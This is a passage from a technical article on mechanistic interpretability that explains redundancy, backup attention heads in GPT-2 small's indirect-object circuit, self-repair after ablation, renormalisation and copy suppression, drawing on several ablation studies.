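Another objection is that the stone example is all-or-nothing, while networks are continuous. Lewis moved towards a continuous account in 2000, when he defined causation by whether changes to one event alter whether, when or how another occurs. On a continuous measure, a partial cause should have some effect. Mueller answers that this effect may be very small when several neurons push a later component towards similar values. Researchers also tend to keep only components whose effect exceeds a threshold, which turns the continuous measure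 into a yes-or-no one.

The threshold makes a large difference in practice. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied models given images that conflict with prior expectations. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-VL, ablating a group of 21 heads changed the answer on a set of examples, and for 85.5% of those examples no single head could change it. Single ablations still lowered the expected answer's margin by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, so each head contributed part of the effect. The heads therefore look highly redundant if researchers count changed answers, but measuring logits reveals each head's contribution. In PaliGemma 3B, no single head could change the answer for 35.3% of the examples, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

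This supports the objection Mueller takes most seriously, which is that several causes of one effect in a network will often be additive, so each has a measurable effect of its own. Mueller concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Researchers had found examples of preemption and demonstrated that overdetermination was possible, but it was unclear where single ablations would miss simultaneous causes.

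Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested additivity more thoroughly than most, by intervening on all 4,096 subsets of a group of 12 neurons. The models answered two-step questions, such as naming the villain who opposes the main character of *The Lion King*, where the intermediate step is Simba and the right answer is Scar. Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with those from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" and measured how far Scar's lead over Simba fell. Across three small language models, a scaled sum of single-neuron effects explained 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs interacted by more than the study's threshold. On average, subsets had less effect than the sum of their single-neuron effects, whereas hidden redundancy would give them more.

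How the neurons were chosen weakens this evidence against hidden causes. Six of the twelve had the largest measured single effects, and Yavuz added the other six using a gradient-based estimate of the same quantity. A neuron whose single effect is near zero because another neuron duplicates it was therefore unlikely to be chosen.

Yavuz also found that in 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it. The change to "Simba" was therefore overdetermined. The original answer, "Scar", instead depended on both subsets, since interfering with either was enough to lose it.

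According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), when a model reasons in writing before it answers, several parallel paths add the answer to the output at once. Each path draws on a different part of the text, such as the question or the model's own reasoning, and the paper describes the paths as functionally interchangeable. Because they are active together, this is closer to overdetermination than to preemption. But if each path simply adds to the answer's logit, removing one would still visibly lower it.

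Chen and colleagues found OR gates in language models, but their results do not show whether both inputs were active in the intact run. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that two largely separate sets of connections can each preserve a model's accuracy, but the proof assumes that the two sets already make nearly equal contributions. None of these results is a clear case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. A clear case would require components that are all active in the intact run and each sufficient on its own, and removing any one of them would have to have an effect near zero even when measured in logits.

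### Duplicated information and duplicated use

Overdetermination and preemption both concern how components affect the output. Researchers also call a network redundant when they can read the same fact from many places inside it. They usually check this with a probe, a small classifier trained to recover the fact from the network's internal activity. If probes succeed at many layers, the information is duplicated, but probes cannot show whether many parts of the network use it.

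In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) show that the two kinds of evidence can differ. They built a detector that reads a model's layers to tell whether a passage was probably in its training data, and scored it by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Leaving any one layer out of the detector changed the AUC by less than 0.007, so no layer held information that the others lacked. They then added noise to single layers of the model itself. Noise at layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B lowered the detector's AUC by 0.001, while noise at layer 6 of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 lowered it by 0.300.

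The detector can therefore do without a layer that the rest of the network relies on. Leaving a layer out of the detector does not change the other layers' activity, but adding noise to the layer affects every layer after it. Later layers get much of their information from earlier ones through the running sum, so the copies are not independent. The layers' positions probably explain part of the difference between the two models, because layer 6 of 48 has far more layers after it than layer 28 of 32. All these figures measure the detector's accuracy, so they do not show whether either model used the information when it wrote its answers.

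Information can also be present in a network without being used for a particular decision. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Othello-GPT, a network trained to continue sequences of moves in the board game Othello. A probe can read the state of the board from the network's activity, and changing that state inside the network changes the predicted moves to match. Late in a game, though, the network often computes its next move before it has computed the state of the board. Almost every empty square is a legal move by then, so the network can predict a legal move without the board state.

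The same paper also warns that stored information may have played a role even if intervening on it leaves behaviour unchanged, because the behaviour could be overdetermined. It proposes running the model repeatedly on the same input with different interventions, which is impossible with a real fire.

A small joint effect can be hard to interpret. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports features in GPT-2 that each respond to one particular name in the indirect object task. Ablating one feature lowered the logit difference by 0.67 on average when its name was the right answer. Ablating fifteen of these features together lowered the mean logit difference over all test prompts only from 3.71 to 3.33. The simpler explanation for this small drop is that most of the fifteen are inactive on any given prompt, but the model may also have the names available elsewhere.

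A model can also depend on neurons that carry no specific information about the question. In a separate experiment, Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B to choose a country's capital from two options. Zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their activity was nearly constant across questions, so the model depended on a steady signal that carried no detectable information about the particular country.

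To find duplicated use, a researcher has to disrupt the parts that act on a fact. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) did this for a model that relied on a name in its prompt. Disrupting any single layer had less effect than disrupting a window of four layers, and the paper concludes that several layers read the name redundantly. It also reports that each layer carries part of the effect, which would mean that no single layer could produce the whole effect alone.

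## Backup heads in a well-studied circuit

The backup heads that Mueller gives as an example of preemption belong to a circuit in GPT-2 small. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a particular behaviour. Wang and colleagues described this one in 2022. It has 26 attention heads and accounts for most of the model's performance on the indirect object task. Other researchers have since ablated the same heads one at a time, in pairs and in whole groups, so their individual and joint effects can be compared.

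### How the circuit picks the right name

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the circuit finds the name that occurs twice, suppresses it and outputs the other one. Wang and colleagues traced this process backwards from the logits using a technique they call path patching. They replaced one head's output with its output on another prompt, but only along the paths to a chosen destination, such as the logits or the input of a later head. They first found the heads that write the answer, then the heads that influence those, and so on.

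| Head type | Number | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | "went", after the first "John" | Record that the preceding word was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | 4 | Second "John" | Attend to "went" and produce the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Final word | Read the signal and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
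| Name movers | 3 | Final word | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Final word | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Final word | Take over from the name movers after an ablation |

The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John. These heads pass on two signals, one for the position of the first "John" and one for the name itself. Wang and colleagues separated the two by replacing the heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts. Reversing the position signal moved the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, and reversing the name signal moved it from 3.55 to 1.77. Reversing both moved it to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The two separate drops sum to 6.32 logits and the joint drop is 6.71, so the two effects are close to additive.

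The three name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from 0. On average they give "Mary" 0.59 of their attention. To check whether these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended entirely to a given name. For all three, that name had one of the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

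In the same test, the negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, have the opposite effect and lower the logit of whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads work against the right answer to hedge the prediction, because training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

### Finding the backups

Most types of head in the circuit have several members that do similar things. Wang and colleagues therefore checked whether they had missed any name movers by mean-ablating all three known ones at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated path patching in the ablated model, they found other heads writing the answer.

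Wang and colleagues labelled eight of these heads backup name movers because they belonged to no other group and had a direct effect of more than 2% after the ablation, a cut-off the researchers call arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers. Of the other four, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one attends more to the first "John", and one attends to the second "John".

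Wang and colleagues also removed heads from the circuit after ablating every head outside it. The logit difference started at 2.62. Removing the name movers 9.9, 10.0 and 9.6 in turn changed it to 2.26, 1.91 and 2.11, so the third removal slightly improved performance. They then removed six of the backups one after another, and the logit difference fell to 0.81. Removing the three name movers lowered it by 0.51 in total, and removing the six backups lowered it by another 1.30. These figures depend on the order of removal, since each backup was removed after the heads it might replace.

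The backups may also have functions other than replacing removed heads. On random tokens repeated in the same order, most of the name movers, negative name movers and backups affect the prediction of the next token. Wang and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts. They expect redundancy to be more common within one narrow task, where heads that function differently elsewhere may happen to do the same thing.

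### Summed and joint damage

Gong and colleagues measured the same heads again in 2026, using zero ablation and prompts built from one sentence template. The intact model's logit difference on these prompts was 2.57.

| Heads ablated | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Joint effect divided by sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.9 |

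Within each group, the joint effect is slightly smaller than the sum of the single effects. The extra damage appears only when both groups are removed. If each group is treated as one component, the interaction between them is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72 logits. Removing the eight backups does 0.30 logits of damage in the intact model and 1.02 after the name movers are removed. The effect of removing a random set of the same size was roughly additive, so the number of heads does not explain the result.

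Removing heads together reveals their redundancy only if the set includes the heads that would replace them. A researcher who removed only the three name movers would find a joint effect of 0.28, close to the 0.30 sum of their individual effects. This could wrongly suggest that the name movers are not redundant and hardly matter, because the heads that replace them would still be in the network.

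The name movers directly add 2.52 logits to the lead of "Mary", almost the whole logit difference, yet removing them reduces that lead by 0.28. The gap means that something else in the network changed to offset the loss. Researchers can infer this without knowing which heads were responsible, but they need to measure the direct contribution as well as the joint effect.

Earlier parts of the circuit are much harder to replace. In the same study, ablating the S-inhibition heads caused a loss of 1.31 logits and ablating the induction heads caused a loss of 1.34, although both groups affect the answer mainly through later heads. Removing these heads, which steer the name movers, does more damage than removing the name movers themselves. This is probably because the backups rely on the same signals as the name movers, so losing those signals disables both.

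With all eleven heads removed, the logit difference is still 1.27, about half of the original, so the documented backups cannot be the only other source of the right answer.

### The hand-off

Gong and colleagues also measured how much each group contributes directly to the logit difference before and after they ablated the name movers.

| Direct contribution | Intact model | Name movers ablated |
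|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The contributions do not add up exactly to the logit difference because other parts of the network, such as the MLP layers, also contribute. The backups nearly triple their contribution, restoring 1.11 of the 2.52 lost logits. The other 133 heads restore another 1.16, so the documented backups account for slightly less than half of the heads' compensation. Part of the rest comes from the two negative name movers, which suppress "Mary" less after the ablation. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation by later heads to these two heads.

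The backups take over gradually. When Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers one at a time, the average drop in performance from ablating a single backup rose from 0.046 logits with all three present to 0.059, 0.083 and then 0.102. Matched random heads showed no such rise. The backups already contributed 0.57 logits before any ablation, so they fit the idea of preemption only loosely.

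These averages also suggest that the backups replace one another. Once the name movers are removed, the eight backups' single effects average 0.102 and sum to about 0.82, but removing all eight together has an effect of 1.02. In the intact model, the single effects sum to 0.37 and the joint effect is smaller, at 0.30. Whether the group looks superadditive or subadditive therefore depends on whether the name movers have also been removed.

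A rise in the backups' direct contribution does not prove that their response keeps the model working. To test this, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact run, so the backups contributed what they normally do but could not respond to the ablation. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, making the total drop about 0.85, compared with 0.28 when the backups could respond.

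The control for this test is less clear-cut. Holding random sets of eight heads at their intact outputs reduced performance by 0.27 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.37, so some of those sets probably reduced it as much as the backups did. Holding another set, chosen by a gradient-based score and containing none of the documented backups, reduced it by 1.36. The backups' response matters, but other heads also respond, and some may matter more.

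### Which backups replace the name movers

The group results don't show how much each of the eight backups contributes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each one separately on 1,000 prompts, before and after ablating all three name movers.

They used resample ablation, with replacements from prompts that have the same template but three unrelated names. Wang and colleagues had used an average over such prompts, and Gong and colleagues had used zeros. Gong and colleagues' main experiments also used only one template, while the other two studies used Wang and colleagues' larger set. Because of these differences, the studies' effect sizes can't be compared directly, but the direction of a change can be.

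| Head | Main behaviour | Single effect | Interaction with the name movers | Effect after ablating the name movers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | Like a name mover | −0.024 | +0.009 | −0.015 |
| 10.1 | Like a name mover | 0.110 | +0.017 | 0.127 |
| 10.10 | Like a name mover | 0.113 | −0.015 | 0.098 |
| 10.6 | Like a name mover | 0.177 | +0.097 | 0.274 |
| 10.2 | Copies both names | 0.052 | +0.260 | 0.312 |
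| 11.9 | Copies both names | 0.045 | +0.066 | 0.111 |
| 9.7 | Attends to second "John" | 0.336 | +0.028 | 0.364 |
| 11.2 | Favours first "John" | −0.359 | +0.596 | 0.237 |

The average effect of a backup head rises from about 0.06 to 0.19 when the name movers are removed, a change in the same direction as Gong and colleagues' result. But the rise is very uneven. Heads 10.2 and 11.2 account for about four-fifths of the summed interactions, and neither is among the four backup heads that behave like name movers.

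Three of those four, 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, matter about as much when the name movers are intact as when they are ablated. They do the same kind of job as the name movers but do not take over for them. This is possible if the heads that copy "Mary" simply add their contributions. It is also compatible with how Wang and colleagues chose the backups. They selected heads with a sufficiently large direct effect after the ablation, which a head could have without its total effect having grown.

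Head 10.10 may still be redundant with something else. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran the model on the three-name prompt and restored only this head's original output, the logit difference rose by 0.481. Removing the head from a normal run lowered it by only 0.113. For name mover 9.9, the rise was 2.575 and the drop was 0.294. Each head contributes much more than the model loses without it, but the three name movers as a group do not explain this gap for 10.10.

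Head 10.2 fits the word "backup" better. Ablating it causes a loss of 0.05 logits in the intact model and 0.31 after the name movers are removed. A search that ranked heads by the effect of ablating each one alone would probably miss it.

Head 11.2 changes from harmful to helpful when the name movers are removed. It normally attends more to the first "John" and writes in favour of that name, so ablating it raises the lead of "Mary" by 0.36 logits. With the name movers gone, ablating it lowers the lead by 0.24. This could happen if the head, which copies what it attends to, shifts its attention towards "Mary". Its interaction of 0.596 includes both the loss of a harmful effect and the gain of a helpful one, so not all of it measures replacement.

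Compensation can also exceed the loss. Name mover 9.6 contributes directly to the right answer, yet ablating it raises the logit difference by 0.473, so changes in other components must more than offset its removal. This fits the earlier series of removals, in which performance improved slightly when Wang and colleagues removed 9.6 after the other two name movers.

### Chains and harmful heads

The interactions have the opposite sign where the circuit passes a signal from one head to another. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the 36 pairs that combine an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, induction or previous token head. All were negative, ranging from −0.004 to −0.503. The strongest interaction was between S-inhibition head 8.6 and induction head 5.5, which have single effects of 1.214 and 1.082. Their joint effect is 1.793, less than the sum of 2.296, because much of what 8.6 passes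 on comes from heads such as 5.5.

A positive interaction does not always mean that two heads can do the same job. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover have positive interactions, but neither head in a pair can do the other's job. For example, ablating the negative name mover 10.7 normally raises the logit difference by 1.25, but raises it by only 0.62 after the S-inhibition head 8.6 has been ablated. The interaction is this change of +0.63.

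The S-inhibition heads probably steer 10.7's attention to "Mary", as they do for the name movers. Without that guidance, 10.7 suppresses the right name less. These heads form a chain, as the induction heads do, but the interaction has the opposite sign because the second head is harmful. A positive interaction is therefore evidence of replacement only when both components help with the task.

The effect of head 10.7 also depends on the name movers. After Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated them, removing 10.7 lowered the logit difference by 0.27, so the head had become helpful. Wang and colleagues had already seen the same reversal in the head's direct effect.

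Erramilli (*Mechanistic Tomography*, 2026) measured interactions between groups of heads in this circuit and again found that the backups matter more when the name movers are removed. Erramilli tested three pairs of groups, and including the interaction between the name movers and the negative name movers improved predictions of new ablations the most. The largest interaction between groups in this circuit may therefore involve heads that oppose each other rather than replace each other.

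### Why ablating every head costs less

Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements help explain why ablating all 144 heads does less damage (3.68 logits) than ablating only the circuit's 26 (4.75 logits). The larger ablation did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 prompts.

The 118 heads outside the circuit help the model when the circuit is intact, but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated. Ablating these heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 in the first case and raises it by 1.08 in the second. The difference between the two effects, −2.52, is the interaction between the circuit and these heads.

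The intact model's logit difference, which Wang and colleagues measured as 3.56 on the same kind of prompts, helps explain this. Only attention heads move information between positions, so nothing about "Mary" or "John" can reach the final word when every head's output is replaced with its output from a prompt with other names. The model should then have no preference between the two names, and a drop of 3.68 is close to the whole original difference.

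Ablating only the circuit goes past that point. It reduces the logit difference by 4.75, which leaves "John" ahead by roughly 1.2 logits, because the remaining heads still process the original prompt. One plausible reason they promote "John" is that the name occurs twice and nothing now suppresses it.

The effect of ablation here also depends on what replaces the heads' outputs. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads with outputs from three-name prompts leaves the model favoring neither "Mary" nor "John". Setting them all to zero may not give the same result, because zeros can disrupt the MLP layers.

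## Self-repair: how later parts of the network offset a removal

Removing the name movers in GPT-2 small reduces the lead of "Mary" by far less than they directly contribute to it. This is an example of self-repair, in which later parts of a network change in a way that offsets some of the loss an ablation causes. Backup heads account for part of the self-repair in the name circuit. Researchers have since found self-repair in larger models and on ordinary text, and some of it comes from parts of the network that never do the removed component's job.

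### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda measure self-repair by comparing two changes:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Self-repair is Δlogit − ΔDE, where Δlogit is the change in the correct next token's logit after a head is ablated, and ΔDE is the change in that head's direct effect on the logit. If nothing later in the network responded to the ablation, self-repair would be zero. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Ablating it changes its direct effect by about −0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is then about −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means the rest of the network offset 0.3 of the 0.5 lost.

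This measure of self-repair can also be negative. In the earlier example, head H had a direct effect of 1.0. Self-repair is 0.7 if head L compensates for the removal of H, and −0.6 if L depends on H. Rushing and Nanda call the second case downstream breakage. Repair and breakage can occur at once in different components, and the measure gives only the net result. It also reveals little about heads that work through other heads, such as the induction heads in the name circuit, because they have almost no direct effect to restore.

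### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues named self-repair the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads in place of severed ones. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the correct next word is "baseball". For each prompt, they ablated every attention and MLP layer, one at a time, and recorded how the direct effects of all later layers changed.

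In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 add much more to the answer's logit, while the contributions of the other attention layers barely changed. Many late MLP layers lower the logit of the most likely answer in the intact model, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

Together, these two responses offset about 70% of the loss at the middle layers, where the effect was strongest. The compensation was roughly proportional to the lost direct effect. At layer 23 of 32, a straight line relating the two explained 92% of the variance. Later attention layers contributed more when the ablated layer was early in the network, but by layer 23 almost all of the response came from MLP layers.

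McGrath and colleagues point out that the output can stay unchanged after an ablation for two different reasons, erasure and replacement. Suppose an early layer adds 2 to the right answer's logit. In erasure, a later layer subtracts whatever the early layer added. In replacement, the later layer adds 2 only when the early layer's contribution is missing.

| Quantity | Erasure | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
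| Logit with both layers intact | 0 | 2 |
| Logit with the early layer ablated | 0 | 2 |
| Logit with the later layer ablated | 2 | 2 |
| Logit with both ablated | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair after ablating the early layer | 2 | 2 |
| Interaction | +2 | +2 |
| Joint effect | 0 | 2 |

Self-repair and the interaction are the same in both columns, but the joint effect differs, and only the second network is redundant. Under erasure, the early layer has no lasting effect on the answer, so removing it leaves nothing to replace. In the Chinchilla model, the MLP layers erase only part of what the attention layers add. Even so, the share of the 70% that comes from reduced erasure is not evidence that one layer can do another's job.

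### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads on general text, because a whole attention layer is a large part of a network and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Their main experiment covered every head in Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, on a million tokens from its training data. They used resample ablation, which replaces a head's output with its output on unrelated text, and repeated the measurement in other models, including GPT-2 medium and Llama-7B.

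Most heads have a noticeable direct effect on only a few tokens, so for each head the researchers focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on these tokens. The repair was partial on average, so ablating a head still lowered the correct token's logit, but by less than the head's direct effect.

Self-repair varies widely around these averages from token to token. For the same head, the network might restore almost nothing on one token and more than the ablation removed on another, so that the ablation improved the prediction. For some heads, such as 20.14 in Pythia-410M, the size of the direct effect hardly indicated how much the ablation would worsen the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation or follow simple rules.

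They also argue that partial repair does limited harm to the search for circuits. A few components matter far more than the rest, and a search will usually find them even if repair shrinks the effect of removing each one alone. Near the cut-off, repair varies so much between components that a search may drop the more important of two.

### Renormalisation

Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair. This is surprising because no attention or MLP layer comes after them. The heads and MLP in each Pythia layer run in parallel, so the last heads do not feed the last MLP. The only step left is the final normalisation.

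Rushing and Nanda derive the size of this effect. Let r be the final vector, u the direction that raises the right token's logit, and S the number by which normalisation divides r. Then:

logit = (r · u) / S

Ablating a last-layer head changes r by some vector d and changes S to S′. The head's direct effect changes by ΔDE = (d · u) / S, which uses the original S. The new logit is:

logit′ = (r · u + d · u) / S′ = (S / S′) · (logit + ΔDE)

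Subtracting the old logit gives the total change, and subtracting ΔDE as well gives the self-repair:

Δlogit = (S / S′ − 1) · logit + (S / S′) · ΔDE

self-repair = (S / S′ − 1) · (logit + ΔDE)

If ablating the head reduces the scale from S to S′, the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the right token's logit is 10, the ablated head contributed 0.5 of it, and S / S′ is 1.03. The new logit is 1.03 × 9.5 = 9.785, so the logit falls by about 0.2 instead of 0.5. The 3% change offsets more than half of the head's contribution because it applies to the whole remaining logit.

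S is proportional to the length of the final vector. Components that raise the same token's logit tend to write in similar directions, so removing one of them usually shortens the vector. Rushing and Nanda checked this for a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. S fell on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. For another head in that layer, zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even though the head had been contributing to it.

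This kind of repair cannot change which of two tokens ranks higher, because it multiplies all logits (after subtracting their average) by the same positive number. It also has less effect on the logit difference than on a single logit. With a logit difference of 3.5 instead of the logit of 10, the same rescaling would restore only 0.03 × 3.0 = 0.09.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that renormalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, which they treat as a rough indication. On many tokens the repair was larger than the direct effect, so they capped values at 100% and set negative values to zero. They note that the result could partly mean that renormalisation outweighs the direct effect in 30% of cases. A researcher can prevent this kind of offset by holding the scaling factor S fixed during an ablation, which also helps when ranking possible backups.

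### Neurons and heads that stop suppressing

The erasure that McGrath and colleagues found in whole MLP layers also occurs in single neurons. Rushing and Nanda describe a component that adds x to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7x, leaving a net contribution of 0.3x. Ablating the first component also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3x rather than x. The difference of 0.7x is the self-repair, and they call this form of self-repair anti-erasure.

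One study ablated a late head in each of four models and measured how every neuron in the last MLP layer responded. A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most helpful neuron restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. Most of the top neurons lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterward.

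Different neurons compensate on different tokens. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens. Roughly 40% of the neurons in the layer also changed slightly in one direction or the other, and these changes largely cancelled out.

Attention heads can suppress predictions too. *Copy Suppression* explains how head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers, does this. In the text "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because the word has already occurred. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. An ablation that preserved only these two steps, attending to a predicted word and suppressing it, kept 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions across general web text.

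Copy suppression leads to self-repair because head 10.7 responds to the current prediction. If a researcher ablates the name movers, earlier components predict "Mary" less strongly, so head 10.7 attends to the name less and suppresses it less. The two negative name movers interact through the same process. Head 10.7 lowers a word's logit, which leaves head 11.10 less to suppress, so when 10.7 is ablated, 11.10 often takes over its job by suppressing more.

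When the name movers predict a name, the negative heads attend to it more, while the backup heads attend to it less. Removing only the part of the name movers' output that directly predicts the name changed most of the backup heads very little, so they appear to respond to a different signal in that output than the negative heads do.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates these two responses in experiments on retrieval heads, which bring forward information from earlier in the text. As the researchers removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one by one, the net backup response grew and copy suppression fell almost to zero. In another experiment, they kept the retrieval heads but blocked their output from directly reaching selected later heads. The suppressing heads again suppressed less, but the backup heads hardly responded, so the backup response must depend at least partly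 on changes that reach the backup heads through other components.

### Switched on, or there all along?

Self-repair could come from a backup component that switches on when another component fails. It could also come from a component that always counteracts another, and does so less when the other is weaker, with no backup involved. An ordinary ablation cannot distinguish these cases because it only compares the network with the signal intact and with the signal removed.

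Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, removed a signal in graded amounts. They asked versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed in only one fact. In each model they identified a "core" of one or two neurons that accounted for 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the correct answer.

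They then set the core neurons to values between their activity on a statement and on its partner, and call this setting a dose, λ. Suppose a core neuron has a value of 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. When the model reads the true statement, λ = +1 leaves the neuron at 6, λ = −1 sets it to 2, and λ = 0 sets it to 4, where it no longer distinguishes true from false.

At each dose they measured how much 81 later units contributed to the right verdict. These units were mostly single neurons, along with some directions in the outputs of heads and MLP layers. A unit's contribution, E, is the amount by which the right verdict's lead falls when its activity on one statement gives way to its activity on the partner, with the core at a matching dose. The proposed law is a straight line:

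E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the unit's contribution that does not depend on the core, and γ measures how strongly the unit's contribution depends on the core's signal. Ahmad and colleagues call the unit a relay if γ is positive, meaning it passes the signal on, and a counterweight if γ is negative, meaning it contributes more to the right verdict as the core contributes less.

One neuron in Qwen shows how a counterweight can look like a backup. On true statements, it works against the right verdict by 2.86 logits in the intact model, but by only 0.50 when the core's signal is fully reversed. The fitted line puts its opposition at 1.78 when the signal is absent. Researchers who ablated the core would therefore measure a gain of about 1.1 logits and might describe the neuron as compensating, although it opposes the right answer in all three cases.

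Of the 81 units, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a slope reliably different from zero. Seven of the others had slopes near zero, and six narrowly missed the threshold. A unit could qualify without fitting a line closely. The fit was usually good, but in the simpler of the paper's two versions, the line explained less than a fifth of the variation for seven of the 68.

After fitting the lines, Ahmad and colleagues also tested doses of +½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at these new doses, depending on the model. A slightly curved line predicted the responses better, and the response levelled off beyond full reversal. The evidence supports a gradual, nearly proportional response within the normal range. It counts against a switch-like response, in which the contribution would stay flat until the signal fell below some level.

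The models' weights also partly reflect the strength of the coupling. Units whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. Ablation does not change these weights, so the correlations support the view that the coupling existed before the ablation.

### Counterweights in the name circuit

Ahmad and colleagues tested the idea outside their own task by applying the method to GPT-2 small, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Seven of the ten later heads they could test followed the law, all as counterweights. Head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope (−0.886), followed by 11.2 (−0.127) and 10.2 (−0.084). Heads 11.2 and 10.2 were the backup heads with the largest interactions with the name movers in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements, so two quite different methods point to the same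 backups as the most responsive.

Two of the three exceptions hardly responded. The third, head 11.10, responded along a curve, but its response became linear when the researchers controlled head 10.7, the other suppressing head, along with the name movers. The curve had come from head 10.7 changing at the same time.

A unit with a negative slope can still support the right answer. Head 10.2 has a small positive effect in the intact model and a larger one after the name movers are removed. One direction in Mistral's attention output also supports the right verdict at every dose, and its fitted contribution rises from 0.22 in the intact model to 0.39 when the signal is reversed. Both count as counterweights, which respond in proportion to a loss, and both replace part of that loss by adding support rather than by doing less harm.

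The straight-line result is therefore more relevant to when compensation begins than to whether one component can replace another. It also conflicts less with earlier work than the debate's title might suggest. McGrath and colleagues had already found that compensation was roughly linear, *Copy Suppression* described opposition that exists before any ablation, and Gong and colleagues saw the backups take over gradually as name movers disappeared.

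Ahmad and colleagues disagree more sharply with Rushing and Nanda about noise. They argue that ordinary ablations give a different dose on every prompt, which could make a regular response look erratic. In the name circuit, mean ablation gave a dose outside the normal range on 40% of prompt pairs for head 9.6 and 8% for head 9.9. This could explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda found, but Ahmad and colleagues tested verdicts on short statements and the name task, not the general text on which that variation appeared. They also chose their 81 units for their connection to words such as "true" and "false", so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for other components.

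The two studies' figures for renormalisation are compatible. Ahmad and colleagues calculated that it explained at most 4.5% of the change in the contributions of three selected neurons, and at most 0.6% at doses within the normal range. Renormalisation also could not explain why some neurons' contributions switched from counting against the right verdict to counting towards it, because it multiplies them by a positive number, which cannot change their sign.

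However, they measured the change in one neuron's contribution, while the 30% estimate concerns the whole logit. A scale factor of 1.03 adds only 0.03 to a neuron's contribution of 1 logit, but 0.3 to a total logit of 10. The interventions also differ. Deleting an output tends to shorten the final vector, while replacing it with the opposite signal doesn't necessarily do so, and a large enough opposite signal lengthens it. Ahmad and colleagues accept that renormalisation matters for deletions, where they say their bound does not apply.

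### Layers that reverse the previous layer

Components also often oppose each other without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what each layer of a model adds to the running sum on about 100,000 tokens of varied text. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated vectors and −1 for opposite ones.

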